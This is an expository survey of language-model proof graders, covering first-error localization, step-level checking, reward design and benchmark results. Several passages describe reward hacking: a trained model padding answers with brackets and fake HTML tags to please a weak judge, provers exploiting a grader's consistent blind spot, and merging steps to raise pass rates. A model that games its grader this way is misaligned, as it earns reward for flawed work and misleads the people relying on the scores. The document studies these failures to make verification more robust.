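# First-error localization and step-level checking in proof graders

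## What a proof grader is asked to find

A proof grader is a language model that reads a mathematical proof written in ordinary language and judges whether it is correct. Researchers use graders to score models on benchmarks, choose the best of several attempts at a problem, and train provers, the language models that write the proofs. The best-documented weakness of graders is false acceptance, which means passing a flawed proof.

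One proposed remedy is to ask the grader for more than a holistic verdict, which is a single judgement on the whole proof. In first-error localization, the grader must name the earliest invalid step or state that there is none, and in step-level checking it must judge every step separately. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that a grader will inspect each line more closely if it has to judge the proof line by line. The paper presents a benchmark of olympiad solutions that human experts marked step by step.

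Grading by language model is something of a fallback. When a problem has a numerical answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the known one, and most reinforcement learning in mathematics has relied on that comparison. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a theorem often has no number to compare, and that a wrong argument can still reach the right number. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read solutions by open models of the time. Among solutions that reached the correct final answer, 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH set contained an error along the way, compared with 3.5% of those to grade-school problems.

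Proof assistants check proofs much more strictly. Lean, the best known in this literature, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, grant that a proof that passes Lean is certain, but note that most mathematicians cannot comfortably read such a proof. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) say in *LeanPRM* that translating an ordinary proof into Lean also takes expert-level effort.

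Better machine translation would not remove the whole difficulty. Lean checks the formal statement it receives, and *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists ways that statement can differ from the original, such as dropping an assumption or reversing an implication. The paper also describes a subtler mismatch. Suppose a written proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, but the step from a to b is invalid. A strong formal prover may still find its own route from a to c, which would establish the theorem even though the written proof is wrong.

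Human experts can grade the written proof itself, but slowly. In Hard2Verify, a response took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. Reinforcement learning requires a grade for every attempt the prover makes, so another language model does the grading.

### How a grade becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the prover writes a group of proofs of the same statement, the grader scores each one, and an update makes the better-scored proofs more likely. In the basic setup of Shao and colleagues, the prover's reward is the grader's score. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

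Suppose the prover writes eight flawed proofs, and the grader correctly fails seven (score 0) but passes one (score 1). The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the accepted proof a weight of about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4 each. The update then raises the probability of every word in the accepted proof, including the sentence that contains the flaw. If the grader had failed all eight, the scores would have been equal and the update would have reinforced nothing. Random errors of this kind mostly add noise. Consistently missing the same kind of flaw is worse, because the grader rewards that flaw each time and the prover learns to produce it more often.

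The effect is easy to produce on purpose. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule, but the reward depended only on the last pair. An answer with only its ending right earned the same reward as a fully correct one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a case with a language model as judge. A small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B-Instruct, scored answers to grade-school problems from 1 to 5. Without a corrective term in the training, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early, and the trained model began to fill its answers with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. That judge was very weak, and it was given the true answer. A grader of research-level proofs is much stronger but has a harder task, and the errors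 it misses are more likely to be mathematical. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites one such outcome from proof writing, in which repeated revision settled on a wrong solution that solver and grader both judged essentially correct.

### Four forms of answer

Proof graders differ in what they must return. A false claim from first-year analysis shows how: *every bounded sequence of real numbers whose consecutive differences tend to 0 converges.* Here is a proof of the kind a prover might write.

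1. Let (xₙ) be a bounded sequence with xₙ₊₁ − xₙ → 0.
2. By the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which guarantees that a bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence, some subsequence converges to a limit L.
3. Because consecutive differences tend to 0, all terms between successive members of this subsequence also stay close to L once n is large.
4. So every term is eventually close to L, and the sequence converges to L.

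The sequence xₙ = sin(√n) refutes the claim. It lies between −1 and 1, and its consecutive terms differ by at most √(n+1) − √n = 1/(√(n+1) + √n), which tends to 0. But √n grows without limit in ever smaller steps, so the sine keeps swinging between values near 1 and values near −1.

The proof fails at step 3. Each difference is small, but the number of terms between two members of the subsequence can grow, and the small differences add up. The terms x₄₁₄₈ and x₄₉₉₆ are both almost exactly 1. Each of the 847 terms between them is within 0.008 of its neighbour, but x₄₅₆₂ is almost exactly −1.

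| Format | A correct output for this proof |
|---|---|
| Holistic verdict | Incorrect (or 0 on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1) |
| Index of the first error | 3 |
| Label for every step | correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect |
| Quoted passage with reason | "all terms between successive members of this subsequence also stay close to L": false, since many small differences can add up to a large one, as in sin(√n) |

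Shao and colleagues use the three-level scale: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Their grader summarises the issues before it gives a score, but in the first version of its training, the reward depended only on the score and was calculated as 1 minus its difference from an expert's score. If the expert gave a 0, a grader could wrongly report that step 2 of the proof above misuses Bolzano–Weierstrass, also give a 0, and receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported issues exist and justify the score.

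An index is much easier to mark than an essay because it either matches the experts' answer or does not. But someone must first divide the proof into steps. Because models broke their solutions into paragraphs so erratically, Zheng and colleagues had another model redo the paragraphing before annotation. Wang and colleagues object that one written step often combines several moves. If steps 2 and 3 above had been one paragraph, the correct index would have covered both a sound use of a theorem and an invalid inference.

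Labels for every step also give the two simpler answers. In Hard2Verify, the grader returns a list of yes and no. A single "no" fails the whole solution, and the first "no" marks the first error. A process reward model, which is trained to give each step a number, works similarly once its user sets a threshold. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) scores a complete solution by multiplying its step probabilities. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.30 for the four steps above, the proof would score about 0.03.

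The fourth format needs no numbering. Huang and Yang's prompt requires each finding to have a "Location", which quotes the phrase or equation where the problem occurs, and an "Issue", which describes and classifies the problem. It also requires a log that goes through the entire solution, so in practice it combines quotation with step-level checking. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small prover on a language model's grades, uses a grading prompt that also requires a quotation. The prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has the grader identify the failing step, restate its claim and explain what is wrong with it. A program can confirm that quoted words appear in the proof, but checking whether the grader's reason is mathematically correct takes an expert or another model.

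### Why the target is usually the first error

Step 4 of the example validly infers convergence from the statement that all terms are eventually close to L, but that statement came from step 3 and is false. Markers could reasonably disagree about whether step 4 is correct. Zheng and colleagues give the same reason for stopping at the first error: if a solution miscalculates x as 2 when it should be 3, later lines may obey every rule of algebra and still use the wrong number. The earliest error avoids this ambiguity because every step before it is sound.

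The practice is older than proof grading. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues, working on grade-school problems, defined a significant error as a step that is incorrect or that rules out a correct solution unless someone revises it, wording that *AutoPRM* (2024) reuses. Lightman and colleagues then collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions to competition problems, a dataset called PRM800K. Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral meaning misleading or unhelpful but technically valid. They trained their reward model only on steps up to the first incorrect one, which kept labelling costs down and made the comparison with whole-solution labels cleaner. They also argued that where no final answer is available, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake.

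According to Wang and colleagues, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to test explicitly whether models can locate a mistake. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 chains of reasoning on tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. Annotators stopped at the first error, and a model scored only if it named exactly that step or correctly reported that there was no error. ProcessBench (2024) applied the task to 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, few of which were open-ended. Hard2Verify (2025) has 200 solutions, most of them to open-ended problems.

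Benchmarks differ in how they treat steps after the first error. ProcessBench tests only whether a grader can find the earliest error and does not label later steps. The Hard2Verify instructions count a step as wrong if it depends in any way on an earlier mistake, following competitions in which only an entirely correct solution earns full marks. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label every step after the first error as incorrect, whether or not it depends on that error.

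The last two conventions would differ on a fifth step stating that L lies within the bounds of the sequence, which follows from steps 1 and 2 alone. Under the Hard2Verify rule, step 4 is wrong and step 5 is correct, while in LeanPRM both are wrong. Another benchmark, PRMBench, marks only the erroneous steps by default. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had to replace its usual score with first-error accuracy, because the usual score would have penalised graders for following their own labelling rule. First-error accuracy is therefore easier to use across benchmarks with different labelling rules.

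Omissions need their own rule because a missing argument has no line to mark. If a proof omits a necessary case, Hard2Verify annotators mark its conclusion as wrong. If the gap affects an intermediate result, they mark the step that states that result. So if a proof argues only for whole numbers but concludes that its claim holds for all positive numbers, the first error is the sentence stating that conclusion, even if every earlier line is true.

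A grader also needs a threshold for what counts as an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification only when it affects the validity of the solution, whereas LeanPRM can mark a true but inadequately supported step as wrong. Huang and Yang separate critical errors, which break the logical chain, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the argument for it is insufficient. They instruct the grader to skip whatever depends on a critical error but still check any independent parts, such as another case. After a justification gap, the grader should assume the conclusion and continue checking. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses the same instructions for critical errors.

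In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reject first-error labels because the earliest slip in a long proof may be a typo in the notation, while the flaw that invalidates the argument comes later. Their experts read the whole proof and record recoverable errors separately from the first fatal one. If step 2 above had contained a wrong subscript, a literal first-error label would fall on step 2, while the label for the first fatal error would stay on step 3. The objection is sound, but it applies more to counting trivial slips as errors than to locating the first error. FaithSieve defines the first error as the earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable, which already excludes the wrong subscript.

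Even with an agreed definition, experts do not always identify the same step as the first error. Each ProcessBench solution went to three annotators, and to as many as five if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 80% of the correct ones but only 48% of the flawed ones. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the proofs whose first error is hardest to locate.

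### Catching a flawed proof and locating its flaw

A grader can reject a flawed proof but identify the wrong line as the error. Scores for rejecting flawed proofs and for locating errors differ, and the following invented counts for 100 proofs show them separately.

| | Accepted | Rejected, true first error named | Rejected, some other step named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 36 | none possible | 4 | 40 |
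| Flawed proofs | 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 |

The grader accepts 36 of 40 correct proofs, a true positive rate of 90%. The other 10% are false rejections. It rejects 45 of 60 flawed proofs, a true negative rate of 75%, and the other 25% are false acceptances. These names apply when "correct" is the positive result. They swap if a paper treats "contains an error" as positive, so a "false positive" in one paper can be a "false negative" in another.

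Plain accuracy, here 81%, depends heavily on the mix of proofs: a grader that accepts everything is 90% accurate on a set with 90% correct proofs. Pandit and colleagues therefore report two measures that weigh both kinds of proof equally. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two rates, in this case 82.5%. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, twice the product divided by the sum:

2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 0.82

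A grader that accepts everything scores 100% on correct proofs and 0% on flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 50%, but its balanced F1, their harmonic mean, is 0. ProcessBench calls this harmonic mean "F1", although the usual F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

If the grader must also locate the error, only 30 of the 60 flawed proofs count as successes. The success rate on flawed proofs then falls from 75% to 50%, balanced accuracy to 70% and balanced F1 to about 64%, even though the grader's output is the same. Wang and colleagues use two simpler figures. Binary accuracy requires only the right verdict (81 of 100 here), while exact accuracy also requires the right step (66 of 100). Labels for every step allow a third, finer score. The output "correct, correct, incorrect, correct" for the bounded-sequence proof detects and locates the flaw, but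 under the Hard2Verify rule it gets step 4 wrong.

The gap is large in real models too. On Hard2Verify in 2025, the step labels of GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, caught 93.7% of the flawed solutions. From the same labels, Pandit and colleagues report a balanced accuracy for locating the first error, which implies that the first "no" fell on the right step in only about 68% of the flawed solutions. In July 2026, Kong and colleagues credited a rejection only if the error and the reasoning also agreed with the experts' notes. This stricter standard lowered the average share of flawed proofs caught by 12.3 percentage points across the eleven models they tested.

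If the reward depends only on the verdict, catching a flawed proof affects it directly, but locating the error does not. If the grader rejects the flawed bounded-sequence proof because of an imaginary fault in step 2, the prover still correctly receives 0. Location matters once the prover uses the grader's report to revise its proof, because a wrong location will lead it to repair a step that was sound. Location probably also matters for verdicts, because a grader that can invent a fault in a flawed proof can also invent one in a correct proof and wrongly reject it.

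## What step-by-step checking can gain and lose in theory

Checking a proof step by step gives a grader more chances to find a flaw but also more chances to object to a sound step. A short calculation shows how both effects depend on the length of the proof.

### Accepting a proof only if every step passes

Most step-level graders fail the whole proof if they fail any one step. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, write this rule as a product. Each step scores 1 if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps and 0 otherwise, and the solution is correct only if the scores multiply to 1. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* applies the same rule to its step-by-step predictions.

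Let f be the false alarm rate, the probability that the grader flags a valid step, and let m be the miss rate, the probability that it overlooks an invalid one. Assume for now that its judgements on different steps are independent and that a flawed proof has exactly one bad step. A correct proof of n steps passes if the grader raises no false alarm on any of them:

P(accept | correct) = (1 − f)ⁿ

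A flawed proof passes if the grader misses the bad step and raises no false alarm on the other n − 1:

P(accept | flawed) = m(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

With f = 0.02 and m = 0.3, these probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.25 for 10 steps, and about 0.45 and 0.14 for 40 steps. Ten steps is a realistic length for a competition proof. The 200 solutions in Hard2Verify contain 1,860 steps, or about nine each, and those that Guo and colleagues collected average five.

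A grader that accepts 98% of valid steps rejects more than half of all correct 40-step proofs. To accept 95% of correct proofs, it would have to reject no more than about 0.5% of valid steps in 10-step proofs and about 0.13% in 40-step proofs.

False acceptance falls from 25% to 14% because the longer proof gives the grader more chances to raise a false alarm, not because the grader is better at finding errors. It still misses the bad step 30% of the time. The extra false alarms reduce the pass rates of correct and flawed proofs by the same factor. Dividing the first formula by the second gives (1 − f)/m, which does not depend on n, so a correct proof is about 3.3 times as likely to pass as a flawed one at either length.

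Removing every false alarm would barely change that ratio, while halving the miss rate would double it. In theory, then, step-level checking helps mainly if a grader misses fewer errors when it must judge each step. Pandit and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but only experiments can test this.

### Rejections that are right by accident

Suppose the bad step is the fifth of ten. With the same rates, the grader rejects the proof about 75% of the time. Its first flag falls on the bad step if it passes the four valid steps before it and then catches the error, which has probability 0.98⁴ × 0.7, or about 65%. In another 8% of cases, it flags a valid step before reaching the error. In the other 3%, it misses the error and then flags a later valid step.

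So about one in seven rejections is correct only by accident, and the proportion grows with proof length. If the bad step is step 20 of 40, the grader rejects the proof 86% of the time, but its first flag is on the right step only 48% of the time. A benchmark that scores only verdicts counts all of these rejections as successes.

### Where the independence assumption fails

Flawed proofs often have several bad steps, especially under the Hard2Verify rule that a step built on a mistake is also wrong. Human experts marked 780 of the benchmark's 1,860 steps as incorrect. The later errors add little protection against accepting a flawed proof. For example, a grader that accepts step 3 of the bounded-sequence proof will normally accept step 4 too, because step 4 does follow from step 3. If misses were independent, a grader with m = 0.3 would miss all three errors in a proof with three bad steps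 only 2.7% of the time.

False alarms also cluster. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested a grader on proofs from FirstProof, a set of research-level problems. The grader rejected two valid proofs of the same problem because both divided by diagonal entries of a positive semi-definite matrix, which may be zero under the strict definition. Experts in the field take those entries to be positive by convention, but the grader lacked that background knowledge.

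Clustering of this kind makes the product formula too pessimistic about correct proofs. Suppose a grader misreads one proof in ten and flags 20% of the valid steps in those proofs, but raises no false alarms in the others. Its average false alarm rate is still 2%. The formula predicts that it will accept 45% of correct 40-step proofs, but it actually accepts about 90%.

The value of f also depends on how the proof is divided into steps. If f stayed at 2% per step, a prover could raise its pass rate from 82% to 90% by merging ten steps into five. Larger steps probably attract more objections, but a prover that controls its own paragraph breaks can still raise its pass rate somewhat by merging steps.

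The miss rate depends on which model wrote the proof. Pandit and colleagues used three 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, both to write solutions and to grade them. All three caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest prover. A miss rate measured on one prover's proofs may not hold for another prover, or for the same prover after more training.

Independence also matters when a system repeats reviews to lower m. *AI Mathematician* (2025) describes a system that runs several reviews of a proof in parallel and rejects the proof if any review finds it flawed. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, study this rule and add versions that examine progressively smaller parts of the proof. Three independent reviews that each miss 30% of flawed proofs would together miss 2.7%. False alarms accumulate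 across reviews as they do across steps. In one comparison, GPT-5-mini's pass rate for correct proofs fell from 91.7% to 85.0%.

Real reviews often share errors, even when they come from different companies' models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Neither study used proofs, but shared errors are at least as plausible there, since different models may misremember the same theorem.

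### Two rules about the burden of proof

First-error localization doesn't specify what a grader should do when unsure. People often confuse two possible defaults. Under an exhibit-a-flaw rule, the grader accepts a proof unless it can point to a specific error, while under a justify-every-step rule, it rejects a proof unless it has established why each step holds.

The rules differ on steps that the grader can neither refute nor justify. Suppose a grader doubts step 3 of the bounded-sequence proof but cannot find a counterexample such as sin(√n) or explain how the small differences add up. It has to pass the proof if it must exhibit a flaw to reject it, but if it must justify every step, it tries to write out why the intermediate terms stay close to L, fails, and rejects the proof.

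In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a grader based on the exhibit-a-flaw rule. A proposer searches the whole solution and smaller parts of it for possible errors. A validator then classifies each one in turn as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The grader rejects a solution if the validator confirms even one serious error, and automatically passes a solution with no proposed errors.

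The advantage of identifying a specific error is that someone can check the rejection without rereading the whole proof. Nie and colleagues argue that checking a proposed error is easier than finding one, and their measurements support this. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of good from bad, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when judging whole research-level solutions and 0.90 when judging specific proposed errors.

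The exhibit-a-flaw rule accepts a proof by default when the proposer finds no flaw, so a flawed proof passes if the proposer misses its errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) states, in an account of AI-assisted work in economic theory, that a verifier that fails to break a claim "does not certify it". With a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correct research-level proofs, the grader of Nie and colleagues still passed 42% of the flawed ones. The same model passed 64% of the flawed proofs when it voted on whole proofs under the same limit, so the rule does not always raise false acceptance.

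Sun's grader instead starts with every step marked open. To mark a step verified, the grader must write out the reasoning in detail and prove or precisely cite each outside theorem. It may call a step flawed only if it can show a definite error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. It can also reject a proof without finding a flaw, which it does if steps are still open after five consecutive rounds without progress.

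This leaves a written justification for every acceptance, but a rejection may mean only that the grader could not follow the argument. A correct proof that relies on an unfamiliar theorem is especially likely to be rejected for this reason. The grader may also replace a step's bad argument with a good one of its own and so accept a flawed proof. Sun's prompt forbids such substitutions.

In June 2026, Sun's grader, running on Codex 5.4, checked 21 FirstProof proofs. It accepted none of the ten flawed proofs and rejected three of the eleven valid ones. GPT-5.4, giving a holistic verdict on each proof, accepted 2.3 flawed proofs and rejected 2.7 valid ones on average. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the sample is tiny and the problems are public. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, but Sun suspects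 it had been exposed to the published material.

The table below applies the product formulas to invented rates to show what each rule gives up. In the second row, another check discards 80% of the first row's false alarms but also 5% of its true ones, which gives f = 0.004 and m = 0.335. In the third row, the grader can justify 97% of valid steps but also wrongly justifies 10% of bad ones.

| Rule | Correct proofs accepted, 10 / 40 steps | Flawed proofs accepted, 10 / 40 steps | Ratio of the two rates |
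|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag rejects | 82% / 45% | 25% / 14% | 3.3 |
| Only a confirmed flaw rejects | 96% / 85% | 32% / 29% | 3.0 |
| Every step needs a justification | 74% / 30% | 8% / 3% | 9.7 |

First-error localization is usually closer to the exhibit-a-flaw rule, since a grader that cannot name an invalid step must report that there is none. Huang and Yang also let the grader report justification gaps. This moves localization towards the other rule, because the grader can then flag a step without showing that the step's conclusion is false.

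The better default depends on what happens to accepted proofs. Nie and colleagues want to avoid discarding a rare valid discovery, and they assume that human experts will read whatever passes. In reinforcement learning, nobody reads most of the accepted proofs, and every false acceptance rewards the model for a flawed proof.

### When correct proofs are rare

Suppose a prover makes 1,000 attempts at hard theorems and 1% of them are correct. The grader passes 90% of the correct proofs and 5% of the flawed ones. It rewards 9 correct proofs and about 50 flawed ones, so about 85% of the rewarded proofs are flawed.

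*Odds Law* (2026) puts the calculation in terms of odds. If the grader's errors depend only on whether the proof is correct, acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by the pass rate for correct proofs divided by the pass rate for flawed ones. Here the odds start at 1 to 99 and the ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, so the odds become 18 to 99, or a 15% chance that an accepted proof is correct. For half of the rewarded proofs to be correct, the grader would have to cut its false acceptance rate from 5% to about 0.9%. If 10% of attempts were correct, the original grader would exceed that target, and a third of the rewarded proofs would be flawed.

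If the table's ratios are used in the same formula with a 1% success rate, about 97% of accepted proofs would be flawed under the any-flag rule, whatever their length, and about 91% under the justify-every-step rule.

Training can still improve a model when many of the proofs it rewards are flawed. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training with a grader that makes random errors. In its analysis, the direction of learning depends on J, the pass rate for correct proofs minus the pass rate for flawed ones. Correct answers become more common during training if J is positive and less common if it is negative. Experiments with a small Qwen model on programming tasks, with grading errors added artificially, reproduced this change of direction at zero.

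In the example above, the average reward over all 1,000 attempts is 0.0585. A correct proof earns 0.90 on average, well above that figure, and a flawed one earns 0.05, slightly below it, so training still mildly discourages a typical flawed proof. Flawed proofs receive most of the total reward only because there are so many of them.

As proofs grow from 10 to 40 steps, false alarms lower the any-flag grader's J from 0.57 to 0.31. In this model, learning from longer proofs should therefore be slower, even though fewer flawed ones pass. Rad and colleagues also assume that the prover sometimes succeeds. With a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct proof, and about a third of those groups contain a flawed proof that the grader accepts.

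The reassurance depends on the errors being random. Suppose instead that the grader always misses one invalid argument, which appears in 5% of flawed proofs, and catches every other flaw. The average false acceptance rate and the 85% are unchanged. But a proof with that argument earns a reward of 1, while a correct proof earns 0.90 on average. Training will favour such proofs over correct ones, and as the prover uses the argument more often, the false acceptance rate will climb well above the initial 5%.

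Step-level checking does not prevent this if the grader still misses the error when it checks the step containing it. A miss rate of 0.3 could mean that the grader misses every kind of error 30% of the time, or that it always misses one kind that accounts for 30% of flawed proofs. In the second case, a 10-step proof with that error passes 83% of the time, slightly more often than a correct one.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach the same conclusion from 58 studies of imperfect reward checkers, mostly for final answers and code. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though they could also lower final accuracy when the training budget was limited. When the model could learn to trigger false acceptances, training stalled or collapsed, sometimes even when these errors were rare at first.

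Concentrated errors are not always exploitable, however. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), repairing the tests for 18 of 250 programming tasks would have removed about half of the false acceptances, yet the share of false acceptances did not grow during training. A model can choose how to argue but not which task it receives, so a blind spot for a type of argument is more dangerous than one for a particular theorem.

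Rising rewards do not show whether the grader is accepting wrong proofs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that, if the grader accepts every correct response, the record of prompts, responses and verdicts looks the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. Detecting these errors requires separate information about correctness, such as an expert audit of a sample of accepted proofs.

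## How well models find the first error on human-marked proofs

The last section used invented miss rates and false alarm rates. Measured rates come from benchmarks in which people have marked the first error in each argument. The four main benchmarks range from word puzzles to doctoral examination problems. Human markers agree less often on harder material, so the scores there are less certain.

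### Word puzzles and final-answer problems

BIG-Bench Mistake (2023) contains solutions to puzzles, not proofs. Tyen and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 write out its reasoning on five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects as they change hands, deducing an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets. For the first four, they chose chains of reasoning so that 85% ended in a wrong answer, and at least three annotators without special expertise marked each chain. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.979 on every task, where 1 means complete agreement. A program marked most of the bracket chains.

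Models did far worse than these annotators. GPT-4, the best of the five models, found the first mistake or correctly reported none in 52.9% of chains, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 14.8%. Tyen and colleagues tried three prompts, which required one answer per chain, a yes or no per step, or written reasoning about each step. The more output a prompt required, the more often models reported mistakes in chains that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra output is another chance to report a mistake, which is also how false alarms accumulate in the product formula.

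*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeated the test with reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The paper compared them with GPT-4's results from the one-answer prompt, which was the prompt GPT-4 did worst with overall. The table adds GPT-4's best result on each task from the original paper.

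| Task (% correct) | GPT-4, one answer per chain | GPT-4, best of three prompts | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 44.3 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Deducing an order | 40.7 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Tracking objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 44.3 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

Both reasoning models are from OpenAI. Under the one-answer prompt, o3 more than doubled GPT-4's average. But GPT-4 had already reached 90.7% on tracking objects when it wrote out its reasoning for each step, and the newer models barely improved on that. Sorting words remained hard even for o3, although untrained people easily agreed on the mistakes.

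ProcessBench (2024) applied the same task to mathematics. It contains 400 solutions to grade-school problems and 1,000 solutions to problems from each of three harder sets, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise and had passed an examination. They still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Even on flawed grade-school solutions, the first three annotators agreed on the error only 67% of the time.

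ProcessBench uses a balanced F1 score, on a scale up to 100, and counts a flawed solution as caught only if the grader identifies the step with the first error. The best model in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-mini, which averaged 87.9. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 71.5, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Scores were generally lower on harder problems. For example, o1-mini scored 93.2 on grade-school problems and 82.4 on Omni-MATH.

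Existing process reward models did much worse, averaging between 26.6 and 42.1. Some were trained on automatic labels, which rated a step by how often a model went on to reach the right final answer. Such labels are misleading when models reach right answers through wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues also trained a process reward model on PRM800K's human labels, and it averaged 56.5.

These scores probably overstate how well the same models would grade proofs. Half of the ProcessBench solutions end in a wrong answer, and these make up 1,700 of the 2,221 flawed solutions. A grader that can solve the problem can therefore detect that most of the flawed solutions contain an error by comparing final answers, though it still has to find the step where the error occurs. A proof of a given statement usually has no final answer to compare.

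### Olympiad solutions: Hard2Verify

Hard2Verify (Pandit et al., 2025) largely removes that hint, since 78.5% of its samples are open-ended. Its 80 problems come from ten recent competitions and shortlists, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem. Removing garbled outputs and solutions with only a few long, dense steps left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

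Marking the 200 responses took over 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They could consult official solutions, software and language models, and their initial marking went through three rounds of review. The published percentages imply that only 42 of the responses were entirely correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct.

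Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders. The first three columns of figures below are for the verdict on the whole response, which the researchers derived from the grader's judgement of each step. The last column is for identifying the first error.

| Grader (2025) | Correct responses accepted | Flawed responses rejected | Balanced F1, verdict | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 89.5 | 69.7 |
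| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 80% | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| o3 | 90% | 76% | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 56% | 78% | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 20% | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98% | 16% | 28.2 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed responses and accepted 36 of the 42 correct ones, for a score of 89.5. When a different prompt asked only for the first error, it identified the right step in 99 of the flawed responses and found no error in 33 of the correct ones, for a score of 69.7. Taking the first error from GPT-5's step labels instead gives 75.7, so about 14 of the 20 points between the two scores come from the harder task and about 6 from the prompt. The next section examines this difference.

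Weak graders failed by marking nearly every step correct. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of correct steps but caught only 14% of incorrect ones. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct caught 10%, so as a source of rewards it would have approved nearly everything. GPT-5 caught 79% while still accepting 94% of correct steps. Strong and weak graders therefore differed almost entirely in how many errors they missed. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had scored a respectable 58.0 on ProcessBench, but on Hard2Verify it named the true first error in only 2 of 158 flawed responses.

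The score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify for a different reason. The model rejected 78% of flawed responses but first flagged the right step in only 28%, so nearly two-thirds of those rejections located the error incorrectly. It also rejected 44% of correct responses. These percentages appear to come from 100 responses, since Pandit and colleagues used another 100 to set the model's threshold.

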